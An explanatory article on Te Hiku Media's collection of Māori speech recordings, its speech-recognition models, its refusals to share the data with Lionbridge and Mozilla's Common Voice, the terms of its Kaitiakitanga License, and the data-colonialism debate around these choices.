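# Te Hiku Media's refusal to share Māori speech data with technology companies and open datasets

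## Te Hiku Media and its Māori recordings

Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station and technology developer in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. It holds a large archive of spoken te reo Māori (the Māori language), and since 2018 it has built software that transcribes it. During that time, it has refused to sell recordings to companies or add them to datasets that anyone may download. In 2023 it criticised OpenAI for training a speech model on Māori audio from the web. Developers train speech software on recordings, and few recordings of te reo Māori are in a form that a machine can use, so whoever holds a good collection has a large say in who can build such software well.

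Five iwi (tribes) own the station collectively: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. Its full name is Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, and its own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), dates its founding to 10 December 1990. The government's Charities Register lists it as an incorporated society, with Peter-Lucas Jones as chief executive. Jones is Māori, of Te Aupōuri and Ngāi Takoto. Keoni Mahelona, the chief technology officer, is a Native Hawaiian engineer and physicist. The two are life partners and moved to Kaitaia, Jones's home town, in 2012.

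Te Hiku Media is a small organisation. Its total income was NZ$1.1 million in the year to June 2018, when it launched the recording campaign that produced its first speech data. In the year to June 2025 its income was NZ$3.7 million, and it spent slightly more than that.

### How te reo declined

The Native Schools Act of 1867 required schools to teach Māori children only in English. Schools shamed pupils who spoke te reo, and beat some of them. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), the share of Māori who spoke the language fell from 90% to 12% within a generation, as migration to the cities also broke up the communities where children had learned it at home. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), writing as Te Hiku staff, date the rapid decline to between 1900 and 1950 in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language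 Technologies*. Te Hiku bases much of its case for controlling its recordings on this history, arguing that because the state took the language from Māori, Māori should decide what others now do with it.

Māori began campaigning for their language, te reo, in the 1970s. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, agreed that te reo is a taonga, a treasured thing. A year later the Māori Language Act made it an official language, and in 1990 the government began to fund tribal radio stations, including Te Hiku, to broadcast in te reo.

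*State of Te Reo Māori* reports 213,849 speakers in the 2023 census, the most on record, but also that the proportion of Māori who speak the language has been falling. Stats NZ's *People of Māori descent living in Aotearoa New Zealand* puts the population of Māori descent at 978,246, so even if every speaker were Māori, the share would be only about 22%. Kirikowhai Mikaere, a Māori data specialist, cautioned in an RNZ interview (2024) against reading much into the percentages, because the census changed its methods between 2013 and 2023. Fluency is much rarer. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (2024), a Te Hiku paper by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, estimates that there are about 71,000 highly proficient speakers. These are the people who can transcribe old recordings, and their scarcity explains much of what Te Hiku did next.

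### The archive of elders

Te Hiku has two bodies of recordings, which differ in who is speaking and how the station obtained them. The older is the broadcast archive. From its early years, the station aired *Te Hāora o te Reo*, the Māori language hour, in which Tūnganekore (Cissy) Midtgard interviewed elders who had grown up speaking te reo. The interviews covered various subjects, but were meant to let listeners hear the region's language from native speakers. Staff also recorded community meetings and the openings of ancestral houses with tape recorders and later video cameras. One recording preserves the voice of Jones's grandmother, Raiha Moeroa, who was born in the late 19th century.

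Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, counted 3,500 hours of audio gathered since November 2014, plus about 1,600 older recordings on cassette, VHS and digital video tape. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, about 1,000 hours of the digitised material are of native speakers. Mahelona described the 3,500 hours as "semi-labeled", with notes on the language, speakers and topics but no transcripts. Such notes help listeners find an interview, but a speech model cannot learn from them.

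In May 2013 elders met at Mahimaru Marae, a tribal meeting place, and decided that the station should go digital. One practical reason was that 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the Far North and could not easily hear the station's recordings. Jones and Mahelona did not want to put the archive on YouTube or Facebook, whose terms would have given those companies rights in it. In 2014, before it had any plans for artificial intelligence, Te Hiku opened its own online platform instead.

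### Why volunteers read sentences aloud

The plans came out of the difficulty of transcribing interviews. In 2016 Jones began a project to interview native speakers in their nineties and show a transcript beside each interview, so that learners could point to an expression and see its meaning. Typing out the interviews was slow, and few people knew the language well enough to do it, so Mahelona turned to automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that converts recorded speech into text.

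An ASR model learns from labelled audio, which consists of recordings paired with transcripts. During training, the software compares its output for each clip with the correct text and adjusts itself to reduce the difference, over many thousands of clips. Te Hiku wanted a model to transcribe its archive, but it needed a transcribed archive to train the model, and only the same few fluent speakers could supply one.

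Jones, Mahelona and Suzanne Duncan, the chief operating officer, avoided the need for transcription by starting with written sentences and having people read them aloud. Reading also required less skill, since many beginners could pronounce a written sentence in te reo even if they could not have followed an elder's speech by ear. Te Hiku chose sentences that covered the full range of the language's sounds.

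Te Hiku first explained the idea to elders and asked them to read phrases at the station, which won their support but could not produce enough speech. In February 2018 it opened the work to everyone through a website, Kōrero Māori. *Te Hiku Media project teaching machines to speak te reo Maori* (Collins, 2018) describes how a visitor recorded the sentence on the screen, played it back and saved it if it sounded right. Other visitors could mark the pronunciation up or down, and language experts also listened to the recordings. Mahelona thought the project needed about 200 hours of speech. In its first days, the website drew 400 users and collected one hour.

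Te Hiku sped up its collection with a competition, offering NZ$5,000 to the community group that submitted the most recordings. Its leaders contacted every Māori group they could find, including kapa haka (performing arts) troupes and canoe-racing teams. In ten days, roughly 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling about 310 hours. The average was 80 recordings per person, but Te Mihinga Komene, an educator, recorded 4,000 phrases herself.

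Published totals for the campaign vary, and they do not all count the same thing. The figures of "more than 300" and 310 hours both refer to the ten days. Duncan and colleagues write that the first model learned from "nearly 400 hours" of campaign recordings, without giving a period. People probably went on recording after the competition closed, since by 2022 Mahelona was reporting 505 hours with an average clip of 6.6 seconds, or around 275,000 clips. Waatea News' *Papa Reo digital vision wins science fund backing* (2019) also gives a figure of 400 hours, but this refers to Māori-language programming that Te Hiku had tagged, and so to broadcasts rather than read sentences.

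The recordings also vary in quality. Reviewers had checked 148 of the 505 hours by 2022, and according to Mahelona's figures, 17% were "poor", for reasons such as incorrect pronunciation. This is a drawback of asking learners to read correct text aloud, because what they say may not match it.

### What Te Hiku promised the contributors

People took part for more than the prize. Komene told the Pulitzer Center that Te Hiku had offered to look after the recordings as kaitiaki, or guardians, and had said that "you still own your audio". The offer was based on kaitiakitanga, guardianship under Māori values. A guardian cares for a thing without owning it outright and answers for it to ancestors, descendants and the living. Te Hiku describes its own position in these terms and writes that it does not own the data in its care.

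In the current description of its recording app, *Kōrero Māori*, Te Hiku Media places all recordings under the Kaitiakitanga License, its own terms of use, and promises to look after them "to ensure positive outcomes for te reo Māori". This emphasizes a benefit to the language as a whole, whereas Komene remembered a right that each speaker keeps in her own voice. The two could conflict, for instance if a contributor wanted to give her recordings to a company that Te Hiku had turned down. But under either version, the station was holding other people's speech for a stated purpose and could hardly treat it as its own to sell or give away.

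Guardianship in this sense still allows the recordings to be used. Te Hiku's written history argues that data should not sit like "a relic in a museum" and warns that communities that withhold knowledge for fear of exploitation may end up keeping it from their own people.

### The first speech model

Te Hiku trained its first model with DeepSpeech, open-source software from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. *Kōrero Māori*, the abstract of a seminar Te Hiku gave at the University of Cambridge, reports a word error rate of 14%.

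Word error rate (WER) is the usual measure of an ASR system. One compares the machine's text with a correct transcript and counts the words that the machine substituted (S), dropped (D) or inserted (I), then divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Te Hiku's motto, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* ("living language transmitted intergenerationally"), has seven words. If the software transcribes *iho* as *ihu* ("nose"), it makes one substitution in seven words, a word error rate (WER) of 1/7, or about 14%. If it also drops the final *ora*, the WER rises to 2/7, or 29%. Adding an extra word as well would raise it to 3/7, or 43%.

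The first model got about one word in seven wrong, which the Pulitzer Center reports as 86% accuracy. At that rate, a transcript of a thousand-word interview would contain about 140 errors. That is too many for a finished transcript, but a fluent speaker could use it as a draft to correct, and Te Hiku used the model this way to speed up work on the archive.

A WER depends on the speech tested, and the seminar abstract does not describe the recordings behind its 14% figure. Duncan and colleagues later reported that the WER had fallen from 27% to 10% since the first version of the model, measured on a benchmark that Te Hiku built from interviews, community meetings and the speech of elders born before 1930. If their first version is the DeepSpeech model, its error rate on this material was nearly double the 14% reported earlier, which would not be surprising for a model trained on people reading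 single sentences off a screen. Te Hiku made all of these measurements itself, and it keeps the benchmark private to protect the language community's control over it, so outsiders cannot rerun the test.

A single WER also doesn't show which errors matter. Many native speakers in the Far North pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, though the spelling stays the same. Leoni and colleagues report that a later version of the model had a better WER but began to split such words, writing *whakamua* ("forward") as the meaningless *haka mua*. Te Hiku held that version back. Adding about 90 hours of Kōrero Māori recordings, which included accents from around the country, helped fix the problem.

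By then Te Hiku Media had trained a model on the read sentences, and staff were transcribing and checking archive audio to train later models. The training data grew from roughly 400 hours to 5,000.

Public money paid for much of this. The Ka Hao fund for Māori digital technology helped pay for the station's first speech recogniser, and Mahelona traces the money for that research to a Māori claim over the radio spectrum used for 4G mobile networks. In October 2019 the government awarded Te Hiku and its partner Dragonfly Data Science a far larger sum, NZ$13 million over seven years, to build Papa Reo, according to RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori for 21st century* (2019). Papa Reo is a platform of language tools that starts with te reo and is meant to extend to New Zealand English and Pacific languages. Spread evenly, the grant comes to almost NZ$1.9 million a year, more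 than the station's income in the year before the award. The grant did not oblige Te Hiku to open its collection. Under Papa Reo the station does not release Māori data openly, and it decides each request for access according to tikanga, Māori customs and protocols.

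## The requests Te Hiku refused and the licence it wrote instead

Outsiders began asking for Māori speech within months of the 2018 campaign. In mid-2018, Lionbridge, a US translation company working for a client it did not name, offered Māori speakers US$45 an hour to record their voices. Te Hiku refused and published its refusal with a video. According to 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational’s forays* (2018), the recordings were for speech recognition in te reo, which Te Hiku was also building. Jones objected that American companies would translate their apps into Indigenous languages and sell them back to the speakers of those languages. Lionbridge replied that its work would support a language often neglected in technology.

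Lionbridge wanted new recordings, and it could hire readers one at a time. Te Hiku could withhold its archive, its contacts and its approval, but it could not stop speakers from accepting the money. If the rate applied to an hour of finished audio, the 310 hours that Te Hiku gathered in ten days would have cost only about US$14,000 in fees. But a foreign company would probably have found it harder to get the same turnout. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined Te Hiku's project, told the Pulitzer Center that only a Māori organisation could have done it.

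In late 2018 Kelly Davis, then at Mozilla, asked Te Hiku to add its recordings to Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of donated speech. Mozilla was a more sympathetic applicant than Lionbridge because it is a non-profit, it wanted to publish the data for everyone, and Te Hiku had trained its first model with Mozilla's free software. Jones still declined. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which sets the terms for its online language tools, gives the general reason for not opening the data, which is that most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public goods. Anyone may download an open dataset, but turning it into a product takes engineers and computers. If Te Hiku had agreed, any company it had turned down, including Lionbridge's client, could have taken the recordings from Common Voice as soon as they were published.

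By 2021 Te Hiku had reportedly received about a dozen other requests, but the reports describe them only in general terms. Jones and Mahelona have criticised Duolingo, the language-learning app, for seeking Māori data to build tools that it could market back to Māori. But the Pulitzer Center describes Duolingo as working with Māori speakers, which is different from asking Te Hiku for its collection.

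According to RNZ's *Duolingo app to add te reo Māori course for beginners* (2020), Gary Pointon, who had used the app to learn Spanish and French, lobbied Duolingo for a Māori course. Duolingo had him try some scripts, then asked him to form a team, which the broadcaster and te reo teacher Stacey Morrison joined. Myra Awodey, who led the project at Duolingo, said the company believed "that the speakers own the language". The team was writing a beginners' curriculum for a free app with advertising, and RNZ mentions no plan to collect speech for training models. By December 2020, according to RNZ's *Duolingo’s te reo Māori course release pushed back* (2020), the teachers had paused the work because of the pandemic, and Duolingo had no new launch date.

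That leaves two documented refusals. Te Hiku turned down Lionbridge, a company that was paying for speech data, and Mozilla, a charity that would have given the data away.

### What a speaker gives up under CC0

Common Voice releases its recordings under CC0, a legal tool from the non-profit Creative Commons. Copyright lets the owner of a recording stop others from copying it, and an ordinary licence lets them copy it on conditions, such as giving credit. An owner who applies CC0 permanently waives copyright and related rights worldwide. Some countries do not let people waive all of these rights, so CC0 includes a fallback licence that lets anyone use the work for any purpose, without payment or conditions. The owner can revoke neither the waiver nor the licence.

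As far as copyright goes, a company that downloads a CC0 recording may therefore use it in a commercial voice assistant or a surveillance system. It does not have to credit the speaker, share its profits or publish the model it trains.

Only a rights holder can make this waiver. Common Voice's *Community Playbook* explains that copyrighted works cannot enter the collection unless their owners first agree to CC0. Te Hiku had told contributors that they still owned their audio, so even if it had wanted to say yes to Davis, it would arguably have had to ask each of some 2,500 people to give up their rights permanently.

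Creative Commons now reports doubts about using such terms for every kind of data. It has worked with major research funders to make CC0 or its attribution licence, CC BY, their common standard. *CC licenses, data governance and the African context* (2026), published by Creative Commons, relays researchers' question about whether the organisation could also support community-driven alternatives where its own licences fall short. It concedes that standard terms often treat local languages as interchangeable with generic datasets.

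### The terms of the Kaitiakitanga License

Te Hiku wrote the Kaitiakitanga License so that it could share data with people and for purposes it approves. According to the Pulitzer Center, applicants for access must respect Māori values, stay within the bounds of consent, and pass any benefits back to Māori. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, Te Hiku says it reinvests the benefits in its language mission, so contributors should not expect payment.

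Companies can apply too. Jones and Mahelona expect to have to work with large technology firms one day if they want voice assistants on ordinary phones to speak te reo, and Jones described the licence as preparation for this. Te Hiku has similar rules for its own projects. Data scientists who join from outside must ask before they try something with the recordings, and Te Hiku has let some go because, in Jones's words, they "just want access to our data".

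The licence comes in several versions. One covers the Papa Reo API, a service that takes audio from a developer's program and returns results such as a transcript. Te Hiku remains the guardian of the service. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports that users may not use it for surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora (collections of language data), mining Māori data, or anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles. Everyone who wants access must first sign a legally binding agreement to follow these restrictions.

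Without the ban on building corpora, a developer could run thousands of hours of Māori radio through the service and pair each clip with its transcript. This would produce labelled audio without using Te Hiku's recordings, and a model trained on it would reproduce much of Te Hiku's own model, including its mistakes. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its transcription website, has the same ban, and its wording makes no exception for Māori developers. Another tribe that wanted to train its own model on Kaituhi transcripts would apparently need Te Hiku's agreement.

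Users of both services keep guardianship of what they submit. If a tribe uploads an elder's interview for transcription, the tribe remains its kaitiaki and decides whether Te Hiku may use the recording to improve the service. Rongo, an app that scores learners' pronunciation, processes speech on the learner's phone, and Te Hiku Media receives no data unless the learner chooses to share it. But if a learner shares a recording, Te Hiku becomes the kaitiaki of the recording and the scores and progress data attached to it. Te Hiku may then train its own speech models on the material, for purposes that fit its values and support te reo.

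Te Hiku calls the licence "a living license" and expects to change it over time. This suits a guardian who cannot foresee every use, but it would worry a company planning a product. Unlike CC0, whose terms can never get worse for a user, the Kaitiakitanga licence makes licensees depend on Te Hiku's judgement of what fits tikanga, and that judgement may change.

### One recorded sentence under three sets of terms

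Suppose a volunteer reads one sentence of te reo into her phone. The table shows what would happen to her recording under a CC0 release, a sale of all her rights, and Te Hiku's licence.

| | CC0 release | Sale to a company | Kaitiakitanga License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may copy it? | Anyone | The company and anyone it permits | Te Hiku and anyone it approves |
| Who may train a model on it? | Anyone, for any purpose | The company and anyone it permits, for any purpose | Te Hiku and approved users, for purposes that fit tikanga |
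| Who may sell the result? | Anyone, owing her nothing | The company, owing her only the fee | An approved user, if the benefits return to Māori |
| Who may withdraw the recording? | No one can recall copies already released | The company; she can only if her contract allows it | Te Hiku can end access; she would have to ask it |

At Lionbridge's rate, she would earn about seven US cents a sentence. This assumes her sentences would be as long as the recordings from Te Hiku's ten-day competition, which averaged about 5.6 seconds, or about 645 sentences per hour of finished audio. She could try to negotiate limits on what the buyer does with her voice. The Māori technologist Karaitiana Taiuru warned in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, his response to Te Hiku's video about Lionbridge, that without any agreement a third party can own a digitised voice and reuse it in other projects.

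Under all three arrangements, a speaker achieves little by withdrawing her clips once someone has trained a model on them, because deleting the clips does not undo their effect on the model. To remove that effect reliably, the developer would have to retrain the model without them. This is a practical reason to decide on permission before anyone gets a copy, as Te Hiku does.

The licence also moves some of the decision from the speaker to a group, and it is not obvious which group. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a similar case. A researcher named Keegan built a synthetic Māori voice from the speech of a woman named Katipa. Under ordinary intellectual property law, the voice belongs to Katipa. Keegan holds that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, because she received it from her ancestors and must protect it for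 her grandchildren. He has withheld the voice from public release and is discussing its guardianship with her three tribes. Te Hiku belongs to five tribes of the Far North, but its campaign drew speakers with accents from around the country. By Keegan's reasoning, some of those speakers' own tribes would also have a claim to guardianship.

### Who has used the licence

In April 2022 the Pulitzer Center reported that no organisation other than Te Hiku had yet used the licence. The New Zealand government's Service Innovation Lab, a team that worked across agencies to improve public services, also adopted it, possibly before 2022. In an undated notice, *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, the team made the licence its default for content derived from Māori knowledge, with Te Hiku's permission. It kept standard open licences for its code and other content. The two accounts can both be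 right, because the Lab applied the licence to its own material, whereas the Pulitzer Center was discussing access to Te Hiku's data.

Other groups must ask before copying the licence's text, because Te Hiku holds the copyright. Te Hiku encourages them to write their own licences, and its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) links to a practical guide. On the same page, Te Hiku says that interest in the licence is growing and that it will answer requests from Indigenous communities and their supporters first.

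In the best-documented sharing agreement, Te Hiku was the recipient. RNZ, the public broadcaster, announced in *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) that it would supply old radio recordings to help train Te Hiku's tools, the first time it had opened its archive for AI development. RNZ and Te Hiku signed the agreement in December 2023. Ngā Taonga, the audiovisual archive that holds the recordings, then consulted Māori through an online meeting and direct talks with people and tribes.

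The three organisations then agreed on four conditions. No one may profit from the access. RNZ supplies only unrestricted material that has already been on air. Te Hiku may not rebroadcast the material or reuse it beyond what the three organisations agreed, and a review will check how well the tools handle dialects and names that have fallen out of use. The first batch of material came from a collection that was already open to the public. Te Hiku has accepted limits on its use of other people's recordings much like those it sets on the use of its own.

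The University of Auckland's Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound has also worked with Te Hiku. The university's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes the archive's plan to run sample recordings through Te Hiku's transcription tool and compare the output with human transcripts. The archive's holdings are a hard test because they include regional dialects, chants and songs, and their sound quality is uneven. Academic researchers also consulted Te Hiku in their work for *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Corpus* (2022).

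Cases of Te Hiku sharing its own recordings are harder to find. The closest involves a Cook Islands researcher who, according to the Pulitzer Center, used the te reo data as a base for a speech model in a related language. The model reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of Cook Islands speech. It is unclear whether the researcher received recordings or a model already trained on them. Te Hiku mostly shares its tools, and in 2018 it promised Māori developers free access to them.

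### Whether the licence would hold up in court

The Pulitzer Center also noted doubts about whether Te Hiku could enforce the licence, and no court is known to have ruled on it. Te Hiku's position is strongest against people who have signed an agreement with it. A developer who accepts the API agreement and then builds a Māori corpus has broken a contract, and Te Hiku could sue if it discovered the breach.

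A company that obtained the recordings some other way would not have agreed to the licence, so Te Hiku or the speakers would have to rely mainly on copyright. Copyright fits guardianship badly because it belongs to particular owners and expires after a set term, while a people's duty to look after its language is shared and does not expire. Copyright also protects a recording but not the language spoken in it.

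New Zealand law does little to fill the gap. Kukutai, who co-founded the Māori data sovereignty network, points out that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights. She concludes that Māori communities may be the best defence against misuse. TKRI (2024), a research institute at the University of Waikato, writes in its intellectual property guidelines that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports such rights but creates no direct way to enforce them. TKRI calls for changes to New Zealand's intellectual property law. In June 2026, Waatea News' *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (2026) reported that experts were still calling for Indigenous data licences that recognise collective ownership.

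For now, the licence works best as a condition of access. Te Hiku holds the recordings and runs the service, so it can refuse an applicant without going to court.

### Mozilla's alternative to CC0

In 2021, Mozilla began exploring a licence closer to Te Hiku's. Kathleen Siminyu, who worked on Common Voice, told the Pulitzer Center that she wanted people who contribute to a dataset to have a say in its use. According to the article, Te Hiku's licence inspired her.

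On 6 November 2025 the Mozilla Foundation (2025) launched the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities set the terms for their own datasets and may sell them. Te Hiku was probably one influence among several. In *Exciting news! Mozilla Data Collective*, the Common Voice team wrote that contributors had been asking for licences other than CC0 over the previous eight years. Kathy Reid, the platform's head of AI and machine learning, gave further reasons in a 2026 interview with State Library Victoria: developers were scraping data without consent, and media organisations were earning nothing from material they had put online.

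Owners on the platform can limit who uses a dataset and for what purpose. They can also set a price and keep all of it, while the buyer pays Mozilla an extra 5%, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). Payments were not ready at the launch, and Reid still described them as a month or two away in 2026.

Common Voice has stayed under CC0, so a speaker who donates a sentence still gives up her copyright in it. Since October 2025 the Mozilla Foundation has distributed Common Voice only through the Data Collective, where developers must open an account and accept terms of service before they download anything. *Beyond Extraction*, an Open Source Initiative talk about the new platform, presents it as a place for communities that want terms other than full openness.

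There is no public sign that Te Hiku has joined the platform. Joining would meet its main objection to Common Voice by letting it attach its own conditions to the recordings. But each approved download would put a copy on someone else's computer, and Te Hiku would again depend on a contract and on discovering any breach. With the API, developers send in audio and get back text without receiving Te Hiku's recordings.

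## The data colonialism argument and its critics

Jones and Mahelona justify Te Hiku's refusals by comparing the collection of Māori data with colonisation. Mahelona told 1News in August 2018 that Lionbridge's approach to te reo speakers was "the icing on the cake of colonisation". In April 2022 he told the Pulitzer Center that "data is the last frontier of colonization". Te Hiku also accused Lionbridge of "digital colonisation" in a video about the company, according to the Māori technologist Karaitiana Taiuru.

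Academics usually call the idea "data colonialism". *Indigenous-led futures in artificial intelligence* (2026) cites Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's 2019 work for the theory, and *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026) applies it to projects in Māori, Irish, Guaraní and Inuktitut. Māori were using similar words earlier. Waatea News' *Digital dominance the new colonialism* (2015) reported that Taiuru wanted a Māori response to "data colonisation" by libraries, government agencies and companies, which were digitising genealogies and photographs of ancestors without considering Māori concerns. Three years later he criticised Te Hiku for applying the idea to Lionbridge.

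Jones and Mahelona make several claims under this heading, and one can accept some of them without the others.

### Selling the language back

Jones told the Pulitzer Center that "the very people that beat that language out of our mouths" would use Māori data to sell te reo back as a service. He made the same point in a January 2025 interview at Davos, which TRENDS published as *Maori-led AI initiative can revolutionize language preservation, says Peter-Lucas Jones*.

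Taken literally, the accusation is aimed at the wrong people, because New Zealand's schools punished Māori children for speaking te reo and Lionbridge is an American translation company. Mahelona's version is closer to his own people's history. In slides for the 2022 workshop of SIGUL, a research group on under-resourced languages, he blamed the United States for banning "our languages" and American companies for now reselling the data. At Davos, Jones spoke more broadly of people and corporations that "represent" the regimes responsible, which could include companies that did not do the original harm. The complaint is then that Māori would pay outsiders for something the state had taken from them.

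Lionbridge defended its work as help for a neglected language and said it was "100 per cent against cultural appropriation". Jones replied that he doubted the company understood tikanga or cared about it. His reply does not address the claim of neglect, which Mahelona's own slides support. According to the slides, big technology companies "didn't (yet) care", so Te Hiku had to build its own models. But Te Hiku was already developing free tools in 2018, so Māori had an alternative to Lionbridge's client.

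Taiuru objected that Māori sell the language too. He pointed to an online Māori dictionary that charges its users, and to the Māori who coined terms for Android phones and Samsung printers but did not share them. Nobody complained about this, he wrote, until an outsider threatened a Māori business. He praised Te Hiku's work but said the organisation had a conflict of interest because it was competing with Lionbridge for the right to digitise te reo. Of the ten criteria in his own definition of digital colonialism, he thought only one could apply to Lionbridge: digitising people's content without explaining the risks, including the loss of intellectual property rights. He thought that criterion could apply equally to Te Hiku.

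Te Hiku does have a conflict of interest, since its tools are worth more if its rivals lack good recordings. That is a reason to check its claims, though it doesn't make them false. As for Māori commerce, Jones and Mahelona mainly object to outsiders taking the profit, and Te Hiku says it reinvests its benefits in the language. This is a stronger defence of Te Hiku than of a private dictionary, whose owner may keep the money.

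### Whether data is like land

Jones said "Data is the new land" in ITU's *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages* (2022) and repeated the comparison in Waatea News' *Peter Lucas Jones ranked with AI elite* (2024). Mahelona developed it in his slides for SIGUL (2022), writing that people took artifacts and put them in museums in the 18th century, and take data and put it in Common Voice in the 21st. He also compared open data to national parks, for which governments took Indigenous land in the name of the "public good" while claiming to manage it better.

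When a museum takes a carving, the tribe no longer has it, but Te Hiku would still have had all its recordings if it had agreed to Mozilla's request. Mozilla also asked first and took nothing when Te Hiku declined. However, a museum can return a carving, whereas nobody can recall every copy of an open dataset.

The comparison with parks holds up better. A tribe may still be able to visit land that has become a park, but it no longer decides what happens there. Te Hiku would likewise lose authority over its recordings by releasing them. Tahu Kukutai, of the Māori data sovereignty network, pointed the Pulitzer Center to early British censuses as a reason that authority matters. After wars in which they killed thousands of Māori and confiscated land, the British counted the tribes to track how well assimilation was working.

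Taiuru challenged the land comparison more directly in his response to the Lionbridge dispute. He argued that te reo is an official language that the government spends heavily to promote, and that no person, tribe or even Māori as a whole owns it. Campaigners had fought for everyone to use it. He concluded that "No one can colonise te reo Māori and its data." Yet in April 2023 he said in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* that "data is like our land and natural resources", and that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over their data would be "re-colonised".

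One way to reconcile the two is to separate the language from particular records of it. A family can have a claim over a recording of its grandmother saying *whakarongo*, even though nobody can own the word. Taiuru's complaints in 2015 were about records of this kind. His later comments partly fit this reading. In Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o Te Reo Māori* (2025), he said companies "got our language already" and that a language is "not a property right", but also warned that genealogies and oral traditions need careful handling. The 2018 post is harder to fit in, because it denies that anyone can colonise either the language or its data. He may instead have changed his mind after AI companies began training on the web.

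Te Hiku can accept that nobody owns te reo, because a kaitiaki doesn't claim to own what it looks after. The Māori technologist Amber Craig takes a similar position in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026). She treats information as a living taonga to steward rather than own, and compares today's AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed lands that other peoples already lived on. This leaves open the question of who appointed the steward. Members of Te Hiku's own tribes gave it the interviews with its elders, so it has a clear answer for those, but it has a weaker one for the language in general.

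### Who benefits from open data

At a workshop in Hawai'i in March 2019, Jones said that "open source is good for white privilege", because most Māori had not had the chance to learn the skills needed to use the code. Mahelona extended the point to data in slides from 2022, writing that privileged groups may benefit more from public goods and that "open doesn't always work for us". In *Digital Sovereignty*, Jones described the goal as becoming "makers of AI" and securing economic opportunities for Māori.

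The slides also mention the tragedy of the commons, which fits less well. That idea concerns shared resources that people use up, such as an overgrazed pasture, but downloading a recording doesn't use it up. The concern here is that a large company could turn the same recordings into a product first and then control the market.

If Te Hiku published its read sentences, a Māori student or another tribe could still benefit by training a model without asking anyone, even if Google gained more. Keeping the data closed helps those people only if Te Hiku shares it with them. Mahelona describes the licence in his slides as "affirmative action for data, software, etc.", meaning that it should favour people who start with less. Whether it does depends on how many of them get access, and few cases of this have been documented.

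### Te Hiku's use of other people's technology

Te Hiku has itself benefited from open technology. It built its first speech model with Mozilla's free software and later ones with NeMo, an open-source toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mahelona credits NeMo with making the models bilingual and adding punctuation to transcripts. Te Hiku bought a computer with eight NVIDIA processors at half price and trains the models on it in its own building. The slides from 2022 list Amazon's cloud as the host for its data-collection software.

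This leaves Te Hiku open to the criticism that it takes from the commons while refusing to contribute. In slides, Mahelona distinguishes tools from language data, advising Indigenous groups to "embrace open software & hardware" but to keep control of their recordings. Mahelona also recommends paid storage over free platforms such as YouTube. An abstract for a Te Hiku talk at the University of Cambridge also acknowledges the value of open source, but notes that colonisation has limited Indigenous people's access to it.

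The distinction answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well. Mozilla and NVIDIA chose to give their software away, and Te Hiku uses it on their terms, just as it asks others to use its recordings on Te Hiku's terms. Software also reveals little about the people who wrote it, whereas a recording preserves the speaker's voice and sometimes her family's stories.

But the distinction between tools and data isn't always clear. The Pulitzer Center writes that Te Hiku used its recordings to "bootstrap an existing open-source model". If Mozilla had already trained that model on English, then Te Hiku also benefited from English speakers' recordings. Te Hiku's licence covers software as well as data, so the station doesn't offer all its tools on the open terms under which it received others, although ITU describes its recording app as open source. Mahelona's "affirmative action" argument explains this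 pattern better than that distinction does, because he openly asks for unequal terms to offset unequal resources.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is a separate problem. Gianna Leoni, a researcher at Te Hiku, told Te Ao Māori News in 2025 that the data should stay in New Zealand and that paying companies overseas to handle it was wrong. At a business forum in Melbourne that October, Jones proposed a network of small, Indigenous-owned computing centres running on renewable energy (Harley, 2025, *Teaching the machines to speak*). Part of this now exists. *Māori data finds its fortress* (McRoberts, 2026) describes a Māori-owned storage network with seven sites and room for 11 petabytes. At CD quality, Te Hiku's 3,500 hours of more recent audio would fill about 2 terabytes, or 0.02% of that. Māori-owned storage could therefore replace foreign storage, but Te Hiku would still need chips from a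 company like NVIDIA to train its models.

### Who decides how te reo sounds

Mahelona warned in RNZ's *Warning for Pacific people over indigenous data use* (2018) that outsiders design tools around their own values. His example was how software should treat recordings of people who have died. Jones is also concerned about pronunciation. In 2022 he said that Te Hiku's pronunciation app, Rongo, aimed to "restore the native sound of the language" and keep English from creeping in. In 2023 he told Context that it was "up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori".

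Vowel length can change the meaning of a word in te reo. *Keke* means "cake", *kēkē* means "armpit" and *kekē* means "to creak". If a voice assistant gets vowel length wrong, thousands of learners who practise with it may pick up its mistakes.

Taiuru doubts that there is a pure sound to protect. In an essay about ChatGPT, he writes that missionaries already colonised te reo when they translated the Bible, because one dialect became standard and much of the others' vocabulary disappeared. He concludes that AI can "only enhance" the language, and he hopes it will make up for the shortage of teachers. But in the same essay he tells developers to work with Māori experts so that te reo "is not colonised again", which concedes much of what Jones wants.

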